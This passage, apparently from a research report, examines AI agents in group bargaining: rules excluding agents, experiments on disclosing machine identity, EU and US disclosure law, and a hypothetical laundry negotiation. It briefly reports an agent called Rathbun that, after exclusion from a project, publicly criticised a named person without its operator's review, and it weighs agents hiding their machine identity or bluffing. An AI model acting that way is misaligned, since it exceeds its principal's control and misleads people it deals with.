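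The conflict is easier to resolve if one separates a group's rule about who may take part from how its members treat a participant they have let in. The matplotlib maintainers had published their guidelines in advance and applied them to AI agents in general. An agent's participation would have defeated the purpose of teaching beginners. Anyone willing to study the code and vouch for a change could still contribute, including the agent's operator, so the operator would have lost almost nothing by accepting the rule.

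The rules of the 12-point game, by contrast, let the players labelled AI take part, but the other players still gave them less, even in deals that all three joined. An agent that holds out for an equal share here isn't defying a decision to exclude machines, because nobody with the authority to make that decision has made it. The agent can refuse poor offers, make better ones to the other player and reciprocate in proportion, as a human negotiator would for a client.

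Some cases fall in between. Two bargainers might announce a policy of never dealing with machines and then split the machine's share. An agent should defer less to this policy than to the maintainers' rule, because the bargainers profit from it. A rule made in good faith can also do serious harm by shutting out people who rely on an agent because illness or a language barrier keeps them from negotiating in person.

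Even then, the agent has good reason to comply while its principal asks for an exception. An agent in the middle of a dispute is poorly placed to judge whether its own case is an exception. Rathbun expressed no doubt in its log that the refusal was unjust, but it had missed the reason for the refusal. The principal is worse off while waiting, so this compromise works only if someone in the group can hear the appeal and grant an exception.

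Principals can also limit what an agent may do on its own. Zhu and colleagues suggest a veto window, in which the agent queues a proposed action with its reasons, then carries it out unless the user objects. Their participants might welcome that, since 44% preferred the assistant that only recommended moves, while 19% preferred the delegate. Principals could let a delegate facing exclusion make counteroffers within set limits, but require it to get explicit approval before criticising a named person in public or drawing outsiders into the dispute. Rathbun's operator had given up that kind of check by telling the agent to respond without asking.

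A veto window also has drawbacks. Zhu and colleagues note that people who feel obliged to check every action lose much of the benefit of delegating. In the 12-point game, deals usually closed too quickly for any review, so the principal would have to set the limits beforehand.

Zhu and colleagues also point out that when a delegate makes a costly mistake, it is unclear how to divide the blame among the principal, the algorithm and its developers. Shambaugh told Rathbun that responsibility lay with whoever had deployed it. Holding deployers responsible gives principals a reason to set sensible limits, but only if other people can find out who they are. Nobody had managed to trace Rathbun's operator, who came forward voluntarily and is still anonymous.

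## What happens when an agent says it is a machine

An AI agent that says it is a machine may get less cooperation than it would by passing as human. But people who know which partners are machines can learn how machines behave, which helps an agent that behaves well. Several experiments have tested this by varying what people know about their partners.

### The same program with and without a disguise

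*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 698 people in the United States and Canada. Each person played at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a single partner, either another participant or a learning program called S++. The researchers told about half of them the truth about what their partner was and misinformed the rest, so some people played a program they thought was human, and others played a human they thought was a program.

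S++ rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished prolonged defection. Across both labels, participants cooperated with it in 46% of rounds, compared with 41% for human partners. S++ drew more cooperation than real humans when it passed as human, but disclosing that it was a machine reduced cooperation with it by about ten percentage points, to below the level between humans. That gap closed by the end only because cooperation between humans had declined.

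In the first round, the label had no measurable effect. In the second and third, people cooperated less with a supposed bot than with a supposed human, even when both had made the same choices. In the second round, the odds of cooperating were about 1.6 times as high with a supposed human.

The loss could also reinforce itself. S++ starts with a target payoff of 3 points, which is what each player gets when both cooperate. If it earns less than its target, it tries other strategies and gradually lowers the target, and a lower target makes it less likely to aim for mutual cooperation. The target fell further when people knew they were playing a program.

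Advice did not restore cooperation. The researchers told another 190 participants that, according to the data, people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but these participants behaved much the same as those who hadn't received the advice. Talal Rahwan, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *People Don’t Learn to Trust Bots* that people "just stuck to their prejudice" whatever the algorithm did.

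That conclusion may be too pessimistic. Each participant had the same partner throughout, so someone who played the known bot never saw that a human would have been no better. The experiment shows that people cooperate less with a known machine, even after 50 rounds with it, but it didn't test what they would do if they could compare machines with humans.

### Choosing between two candidates

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 975 participants from Britain and the United States. Some were "selectors", who repeatedly chose between two candidates.

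A selector starts each round with 10 points and can keep them or invest them all in one candidate. The investment triples to 30 points, and the candidate decides how many to return. The other candidate gets nothing. Before choosing, the selector can send one question to both candidates, and all three players see the replies. Both candidates commit to a return before they learn the selector's choice.

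Each mixed group had five selectors, five human candidates and five bots running on GPT-4o. The bots' instructions gave them a personality and the rules of the game, but no strategy and no information about earlier rounds. Players were anonymous and met in new combinations every round, so no candidate could build a reputation, and selectors could only learn how each kind of candidate tended to behave.

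In the first experiment, nobody told the participants that bots were present. The bots returned 19.1 points on average and the human candidates 11.4. Selectors could keep 10 points instead of investing, so the average gain was 9.1 points from choosing a bot and 1.4 from choosing a human. Yet selectors chose a bot in 41% of rounds and a human in 45%, and kept their points in the rest.

Selectors could have done better by looking at reply length, which averaged 120 characters for bots and 48 for humans. Always choosing the longer reply would have picked a bot in 95% of the rounds where at least one of the two candidates was a bot. Even in the second half of the game, selectors picked a bot in only 63% of those rounds, about what random choice would have produced.

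Selectors underestimated how much more generous the bots were than the humans. They expected 13.7 points from bots and 12.8 from humans, a difference of 0.9, but the actual difference was 7.7. The researchers' model of how selectors learned suggests that they mistakenly attributed the bots' generosity to humans and the humans' disappointing returns to bots.

This error grew during the game. In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, a conference paper on the first two experiments, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues report that selectors began with roughly accurate expectations of human candidates. By the last round, selectors expected 13.7 points from humans who returned only 9.7, less than the 10 points they could have kept. Hiding the bots' identity protected the bots from any bias against machines, but it also let ungenerous humans benefit from the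 bots' good conduct.

### When selectors could see who was a bot

In the second experiment, all participants knew that some candidates might be bots. Half the groups also saw an icon marking each candidate as human or bot. The table shows what selectors in those groups did over ten rounds.

| | Chose a bot | Chose a human |
|---|---|---|
| First two rounds | 36% | 53% |
| Last five rounds | 54% | 39% |

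These figures understate how strongly selectors preferred one kind of candidate, because they often had no choice between the two. With five humans and five bots, about 56% of pairs contain one of each, 22% contain two humans and 22% contain two bots. Selectors who invested chose a human 59% of the time in the first two rounds and 42% in the last five. If they were equally likely to invest whatever the pair, and h is how often they chose the human from a mixed pair, then

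first two rounds: 0.22 + 0.56h = 0.59, so h is about 0.66

last five rounds: 0.22 + 0.56h = 0.42, so h is about 0.36.

When selectors had a real choice, they therefore went from picking the human about two-thirds of the time to picking the bot about two-thirds of the time.

Selectors preferred humans in the first two rounds even though they expected more from bots, 13.7 points compared with 12.1 from humans. By the final round, they expected 18.2 points from bots and 13.4 from humans. The information from the icons also helped selectors choose better. They fell short of the most they could have earned by 2.7 points a round with the icons and 3.9 without them.

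The early preference for humans (p = 0.038) and the later preference for bots (p = 0.045) are both only just statistically significant. The third experiment, which lasted 18 rounds, makes them more credible because selectors again avoided labelled bots at first and later came to prefer them. The share of rounds in which selectors chose a human settled at around 40%.

But selectors in the third experiment also came to choose bots more often than humans when the bots' identity was hidden. In the second half of those games, they chose a bot in 50% of rounds and a human in 41%. Disclosure may therefore speed up learning that would happen anyway. It also seems to affect what people do after humans disappoint them. Selectors who could see the icons turned to bots, while those who couldn't were more likely to keep their points.

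The human candidates had a reason to form a coalition against the bots. If they had all returned more, selectors would have had less reason to switch. But each gained by returning little and leaving the others to repair the humans' reputation, and they had no way to agree privately. In the second experiment, they returned less as the game went on. Selectors also decided alone, so they passed over machines in the early rounds as individuals, not as a coalition.

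### Popular but less well paid

The bots attracted more investment by giving more away. In the groups with icons in the second experiment, a bot that received an investment kept 10.8 of the 30 points on average, while a human kept 17.8. Multiplying these amounts by how often selectors chose each kind in the last five rounds gives the candidates' earnings per selector:

bots: 0.54 × 10.8 = 5.8 points

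humans: 0.39 × 17.8 = 6.9 points

So the human candidates still earned more as a group, even after selectors came to prefer the bots. The true gap was probably larger, because the calculation uses average returns for the whole game, and humans returned less in the later rounds.

If these bots had been delegates, their principals might have preferred them to return less, even if that attracted fewer selectors. A bot returning 15 points would still have been more generous than most humans and would have kept 15 for its principal. The experiment didn't test whether selectors would have noticed such a small advantage.

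### Known machines and possible machines

People may also react differently to a partner that is certainly a machine than to one that only might be. Dvorak and colleagues compared both cases with a partner known to be human. They let participants have ChatGPT decide for them. Their main experiment had 2,905 participants and covered five games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a trust game.

The researchers combined each participant's decisions into an index of how much they contributed to the players' earnings. The index averaged 0.69 when the partner was human and 0.65 when ChatGPT decided for the partner. In the trust game, for example, 74% of participants trusted a human with their money and 62% trusted ChatGPT.

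When participants didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, the index was 0.71. People in that version handed 41% of their decisions to ChatGPT and expected others to delegate often too. If they had treated an unknown partner as a mixture of human and machine, the index would have been about 0.67. They treated a possible machine like a human instead, which gives an agent a reason not to disclose that it is a machine. People also delegated slightly more often when nobody would find out (41% compared with 38%), perhaps because they anticipated how others would react.

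The comparison may exaggerate the negative effect of disclosure. Participants in the transparent versions made one decision for a human partner and another for ChatGPT, which could have suggested that the two decisions should differ.

They also could not learn, because nobody saw any results between games. ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, and a record of its choices might have won people over or tempted them to exploit it. In the trust game, it often returned little to people who had trusted it, so a record there would probably have hurt its reputation.

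### Why the results differ

The table compares these three experiments with the 12-point game.

| Experiment | Rounds with results shown | Could people compare humans with machines and choose between them? | How did the "machine" behave? | What did the label do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | 50 or more | No | Slightly better than humans at sustaining cooperation | Reduced cooperation throughout |
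| Jiang and colleagues | 10 or 18 | Yes | Much more generous than humans | Put selectors off at first, then helped them find generous partners |
| Dvorak and colleagues | None | No | Varied by game | Reduced trust and cooperation |
| Godazgar and colleagues | 10 | Yes | Like a human, because it was one | Reduced earnings throughout |

The number of rounds can't explain the pattern by itself. Selectors changed their preference within ten rounds, while 50 rounds with S++ had no such effect. Repetition helps only if it gives people useful information. Selectors met both kinds of candidate and saw what each would have returned, so they could learn that bots were better. When people see only a group's total, as in the shared fund that Mutzner and colleagues studied, they can't learn that a machine is generous.

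People must also have something favourable to learn about the agents. The penalty that Godazgar and colleagues measured may have lasted all ten rounds partly because the players labelled AI were no more generous than anyone else. In the partner-choice game, by contrast, the bots returned about two-thirds more than human candidates did. This probably wasn't peculiar to GPT-4o, because when Jiang and colleagues gave five other language models the same instructions, all but one small model also returned more than humans. But a firm could instruct its agent to be much less generous.

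When people can choose their partner, they can easily avoid a machine by picking a human, but they can also switch to the machine later if it proves better. A selector can benefit from a generous candidate only by choosing it. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, people can exploit a machine that always cooperates, as many did in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. A reputation for generosity therefore helps an agent more when others have to rely on it than when they can exploit it.

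Even so, people don't always exploit a cooperative machine they play with repeatedly. In the October 2026 version of their study, with 234 participants, Anwar and Georgalos found that one chat before each repeated prisoner's dilemma raised cooperation with GPT-5.2 from 49% to 84%. In earlier results from 126 participants, chatting before every round had no detectable effect. In the larger experiment, people who chatted every round cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the model than with another human, but the difference was borderline significant and had faded by the last three games.

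GPT-5.2 opened by cooperating in at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first. The study shows that a known machine can get as much cooperation as a human when the two sides can talk. It doesn't measure how disclosure affected cooperation, because everyone who played with GPT-5.2 knew it was an AI.

Disclosure can therefore put an agent at a disadvantage early on, and it can help the agent earn a reputation it deserves, but it doesn't always do either. In Normann and Sternberg's pricing markets, for instance, knowing that an algorithm was present made no significant difference to how often sellers set a high price.

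When both effects occur, they may affect different agents. Selectors met new combinations of candidates each round, so the bots they passed over early weren't necessarily the ones they chose later. This mattered little in the experiment, because all the bots ran on the same model and were similarly generous. Outside the laboratory, agents labelled "AI" run on different models and serve principals with different aims. A person cheated by one of them may avoid the next, much as selectors who couldn't tell bots from humans blamed generous bots for what humans had done.

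## Which disclosure rules follow

Disclosure can make people less willing to cooperate with an agent, so a rule that requires it needs a justification. The usual argument starts from the premise that people are entitled to know whether they are bargaining with a person or a machine. An agent that gets better treatment by hiding that it is a machine benefits from people's false beliefs. More cooperation does not justify misleading people, even if both sides gain from it. Agents should therefore disclose that they are machines.

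### Testing the argument

The entitlement needs the most support, because people have no general right to know everything about a bargaining partner, and they aren't entitled to a piece of information just because they would act on it. Few would say that players must reveal their gender, for example, even though the bias in choosing partners disappeared when Baranski and colleagues hid it.

Whether the other side is a machine bears more directly on the deal itself. Someone who knows they are dealing with an AI agent can ask who will answer for its promises, whether it has the power to sign, and whether a copy of it is also working for a competitor. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give related reasons for disclosure, which is meant to reduce deception, fraud and large-scale manipulation, and to help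 people decide how far to trust what they are dealing with.

The premise about false belief is easier to test. The program Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tested did better when it passed as human, and the results of Dvorak and colleagues suggest that saying nothing can have a similar effect to lying. But if everyone in a market knows that any trader may be a program, an agent that says nothing about itself misleads nobody. The premise holds only where people would assume they were dealing with a person unless told otherwise.

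The argument is hardest to defend when a deception benefits the person deceived. Some people may have earned more in the prisoner's dilemma because they didn't know their partner was a program. But that benefit depends on the program cooperating, and an agent designed to betray its partners would gain from the same false belief. An agent's owner also has an interest in judging the deception harmless. If hiding the labels would help everyone, the organisers can ask participants to agree to it beforehand.

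In the 12-point game, there was no shared gain to appeal to, so hiding the label would only have changed who got the money.

### The person behind the agent

The strongest objection is that labelling an agent can lead others to treat the person it represents unequally, as happened to players presented as delegates in the 12-point game. Someone who sends an agent because they are ill or speak the language badly would have to disclose that they are using one, which leads others to offer them less. If people may hide their gender to avoid bias, it may seem inconsistent to forbid them to hide their use of an agent.

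Some people who dislike the penalty can negotiate for themselves, but those who can't have the most to lose from the rule.

Hiding a partner's gender and hiding that a partner is an AI agent have different effects on what people believe. Players who can't see a partner's gender know that they don't know it, but people who deal with an undisclosed agent usually think it is a person. Making everyone anonymous, and announcing this in advance, would be closer to hiding gender.

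The agent can also withhold its principal's reason for using it, such as an illness, though it has to disclose that it is a machine.

These replies justify disclosure, but disclosure can still do harm. The penalty in the 12-point game persisted, so principals can't count on others getting used to their agents. Whoever requires disclosure should therefore check what happens to the people whose agents comply.

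### What an agent could disclose

An agent can reveal more than the fact that it is a machine, and each further disclosure has its own costs.

| What to disclose | Whom it helps | What it can cost | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it is a machine | Anyone who would assume it was human | Worse terms or exclusion | At first contact, and whenever someone asks |
| Its principal | Anyone who may need to hold somebody responsible | The principal's privacy or commercial plans | At first contact, or at the latest before a binding deal |
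| Limits of its authority | Partners who might rely on an invalid deal | Clues about the principal's limits | Before the first serious offer |
| Its record | People choosing a partner, and reliable agents | A disadvantage for new agents | Before people choose |
| Links with other agents present | Anyone outside the linked group | Confidentiality, and some suspicion | Before bargaining starts, and when a link changes |

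Naming the principal can be expensive. A developer buying neighbouring plots may use an agent so that the owners don't raise their prices. As a compromise, a platform could hold the principal's name and release it in a dispute. That would have helped in the matplotlib case, where nobody could trace the agent's operator.

The agent should explain what kinds of terms it can agree to and when a human must confirm them. Otherwise, its partners may not know whether they have a deal. In the United States, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, an agent can bind its user to a contract without human oversight. But under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, individuals may be able to get out of the contract if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error.

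Links between agents matter most when a majority decides. If two of the three players in the 12-point game were agents for the same principal, they could close a deal without the third player and give that principal all 12 points. Running on the same model is a much weaker link, because unrelated firms often use the same one, but it may still be worth disclosing if the agents tend to make the same choices.

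### Keeping a limit private

A reservation price is the worst price a principal would accept. Suppose a buyer has authorised an agent to pay up to €100 for something the seller would sell for as little as €80. Any price in between benefits both sides. If the agent reveals the €100 limit, the seller can hold out for €99 and take €19 of the €20 gain. Knowing the limit does not help the seller find out who is responsible for the deal or whether it will hold.

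An agent that keeps its limit private doesn't mislead the seller, because people know that negotiators have limits and normally don't reveal them. But if the agent says it can't go above €90 when it can, it creates a false belief. It can instead offer €90 and decline to discuss its limit.

The agent has to consistently decline to say whether it has room to move. If it refuses only when it has none, its refusal reveals that it has reached its limit.

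Human negotiators often bluff about their limits, and many expect others to do the same. An agent that never bluffs gives up that tactic, but people may come to believe it when it calls an offer final. An agent that bluffs runs a greater risk than a person does, because the same software may negotiate thousands of times and its opponents can share what they learn.

### The law in December 2026

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems intended to interact directly with people must design them so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. A firm that builds an agent for its own use counts as a provider too.

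The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, didn't postpone this duty. It gave older systems until 2 December 2026 to start marking the text, images and sound they generate. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains that this delay doesn't apply to systems that interact directly with people.

The European Commission takes the view in its guidelines that agents that negotiate or conclude contracts must disclose that they are artificial and whom they act for. The guidelines are not binding, and the basic duty in Article 50 covers only disclosure that the agent is artificial. The EU's Court of Justice could therefore decide that an agent doesn't have to disclose whom it acts for.

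The duty extends to bargaining in groups. The agent must tell each person, including company representatives, that it is an AI no later than their first interaction. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the agent must also disclose that it is an AI when somebody asks. A line in the terms and conditions doesn't count, and neither does a vague word such as "assistant". Providers can omit the notice if it is obvious that the system is an AI, which the Commission limits to cases with almost no doubt. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

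Article 50's disclosure rule has exclusions that matter in groups. A person who uses AI to draft messages, then properly reviews and sends them, doesn't have to disclose it. The rule also doesn't cover background exchanges between AI systems that aren't intended to reach a person. Two agents would have to tell a human third party that they are machines, but Article 50 doesn't clearly require them to reveal that they had already agreed on a split.

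California's bot law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, makes it illegal to use a bot online only if the person using it intends to mislead someone about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. A person who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. Using an agent to make genuine offers without mentioning that it is a machine probably doesn't break this law, because it doesn't deceive anyone about the offer.

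California's bot disclosure law doesn't exclude groups or businesses, and according to a state Assembly analysis, "person" includes legal entities. But *Business and Professions Code Section 17940* (2024) limits "online" to public-facing websites and applications, so the law may not cover a private negotiation by email. A bill to amend the law, *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025.

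Several other states have their own rules. Maine requires disclosure when a bot used in trade with consumers might mislead them into thinking it is human. Utah requires sellers who use generative AI to disclose it if a consumer asks. But according to DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026), the state laws on chatbots appear to cover only one-to-one interactions with consumers. They would therefore do little for three firms negotiating with one another.

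Newer proposals cover agents that trade, and some would protect those agents' access to platforms. The AI AGENT Act, introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would require large platforms to admit agents that users have authorised, including other companies' agents, on the same terms as the users. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, described the bill as pending in committee that month. Agent providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, and agents would need auditable records. The firm's summary mentions no duty on other users to make deals with the agents.

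The European Law Institute, which drafts model rules, has worked on similar ideas. A proposal in the University of Reading's *Algorithmic Contracts and Consumer Law* (2023) would stop traders from designing websites that block consumers' digital assistants. The principles Rodriguez de las Heras (2025) lists include both disclosing automated decisions and not discriminating against automated systems.

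That non-discrimination may be narrower than it sounds. In the 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, it means that a court can't reject a contract solely because no human reviewed it. The model law also treats an agent's actions as those of the person using it, even if the outcome was unexpected. A valid contract can therefore still give that person a poor share. The model law takes effect only in countries that adopt it, and it leaves people free to insist on human involvement.

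### What else could protect people

A platform could audit what agents earn as well as how often they participate. An auditor who counted only participation would have missed most of the earnings gap in the 12-point game.

Measuring earnings would also have required less data. The results that Godazgar and colleagues report imply that earnings in individual rounds had a standard deviation of about £0.59. To have an 80% chance of detecting the £0.15 gap at the usual 5% threshold, an auditor would need about

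2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.59/0.15)² ≈ 240

rounds played with each label. Detecting the gap in participation, 83.5% against 88.2%, would take about 860 with each. Both estimates treat rounds as independent, so a real audit would probably need more. A platform that hosts thousands of deals could manage this, but a firm that makes ten a year couldn't. The auditor would also need to compare agents with humans who bargained in a similar way, since some agents may earn less because they negotiate badly.

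Showing an agent's past conduct beside its label could stop people from penalising reliable agents for the behaviour of others. The record would need to be tied to a verified identity, or the owner of a dishonest agent could relaunch it under a new name. It should also show when the underlying model or the instructions changed, because an agent's old record may be weak evidence of its new behaviour.

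The contents of the record also matter. If it lists every price the agent has accepted, opponents can work out the agent's limits. If it shows that the agent always cooperates, they may exploit it, as people did with the most cooperative GPT-4 agents. The share of agreements that the agent has kept is safer to publish.

Another option is to hide the labels with everyone's consent. Players would know that a machine was present but not which player it was, as in the Diplomacy tournament with Diplodocus. This removes the false belief that everyone is human while making it hard to single the agent out. But consent means little if people who refuse are shut out of an important market, and players may still identify the agent from how quickly or fluently it writes.

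In the EU, the arrangement would probably break Article 50 when people deal directly with a commercial agent. Consent isn't one of the exceptions, and the European Commission doesn't consider it enough for a website to post a general notice that its services use AI. An agent would also have to reveal itself to anyone who asked. Lawmakers could add an exception for groups that freely choose anonymity, but they would have to stop companies from hiding that choice in their standard terms.

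Groups could also exclude machines by a published rule. Unlike an unspoken preference, a published rule lets principals send a human instead and challenge the reason for the exclusion. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides draft wording that businesses could adapt. The parties can list the automated systems they will accept, or set technical or functional requirements. They also choose what happens if somebody uses a different system. For example, this may count as a breach of contract, or the user may have to honour the system's actions and compensate the other side for any losses.

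These terms are a working draft from May 2026 that the institute hasn't adopted, and they assume that the parties have agreed to them. If two members of a group impose a ban on the third and then divide its share, the ban only formalizes their coalition. A fairer rule would be set before bargaining starts, apply to everyone and allow exceptions for people who can't negotiate without an agent. Even then, a bargaining group has a stronger claim to set such a rule than a dominant platform does, because people can find another group more easily than another platform.

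### Three laundries and one agent

Suppose a hospital in Hamburg needs more laundry capacity than any one local firm has. Any two of three firms, Adler, Brandt and Costa, could handle the work together. The hospital invites them to decide which firms will take part and how to divide an expected profit of €120,000. Adler and Brandt send managers. Costa's owner sends an AI agent rented from a software company. The firms are in effect playing the 12-point game, with each point worth €10,000.

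Article 50 requires the software company to design the agent to disclose that it is an AI, and the Commission would also expect the agent to name Costa. The agent tells both managers this in its first message. It adds that it can agree on how to divide the work and profit, but that the owner must confirm any commitment beyond two years. If Brandt's accountant joins the talks later, the agent must tell the accountant too. The agent doesn't mention the operation. If the firms were in California and negotiating privately by email, the state's bot law probably wouldn't require any of this.

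The owner would accept €30,000. When Adler's manager asks whether the owner would take €35,000, the agent declines to discuss her limits and proposes €40,000 for each firm. The agent shouldn't claim that she has ruled out anything lower. If the manager makes a firm offer of €35,000, it can still accept.

Adler and Brandt then agree to take €60,000 each. The agent offers Adler €70,000, which would leave €50,000 for Costa, but Adler's manager refuses because he would rather work with people. None of the disclosure rules forbids his refusal, and he knew about the agent only because it complied with them.

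The 12-point game gives a rough idea of the cost. In groups with one player labelled AI, that player received about 27% of the group's earnings instead of a third. At that rate, Costa could expect about €32,600 instead of €40,000. The real figure could be very different, since the experiment involved American strangers playing for about £3. Even at €32,600, the owner would do better to send the agent if she would otherwise miss the talks and get nothing.

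The owner could avoid the label by having the agent draft messages that she reviews and sends herself. She would then be the negotiator, and Article 50 wouldn't require her to mention the software. But she would have to read every message properly, which may be more than she can manage while recovering.

The hospital can do more to protect her than either rival is likely to. It could require the firms to keep a record of all offers, which might show whether they refused better terms from the agent than they accepted from each other. A single negotiation provides too little data for a statistical audit, but a hospital group with hundreds of contracts could compare the results of firms that send agents with those of firms that send people.

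The hospital could also ban agents in its invitation, as long as it made an exception for owners who are ill or let them take part later. Costa would then know the rule before committing to the talks. If Adler and Brandt announced a ban on the second day, after learning about the agent, they would be making a rule that gave each of them €20,000 more than an equal split. The hospital could refuse to award the contract on that basis and tell the three firms to start again.
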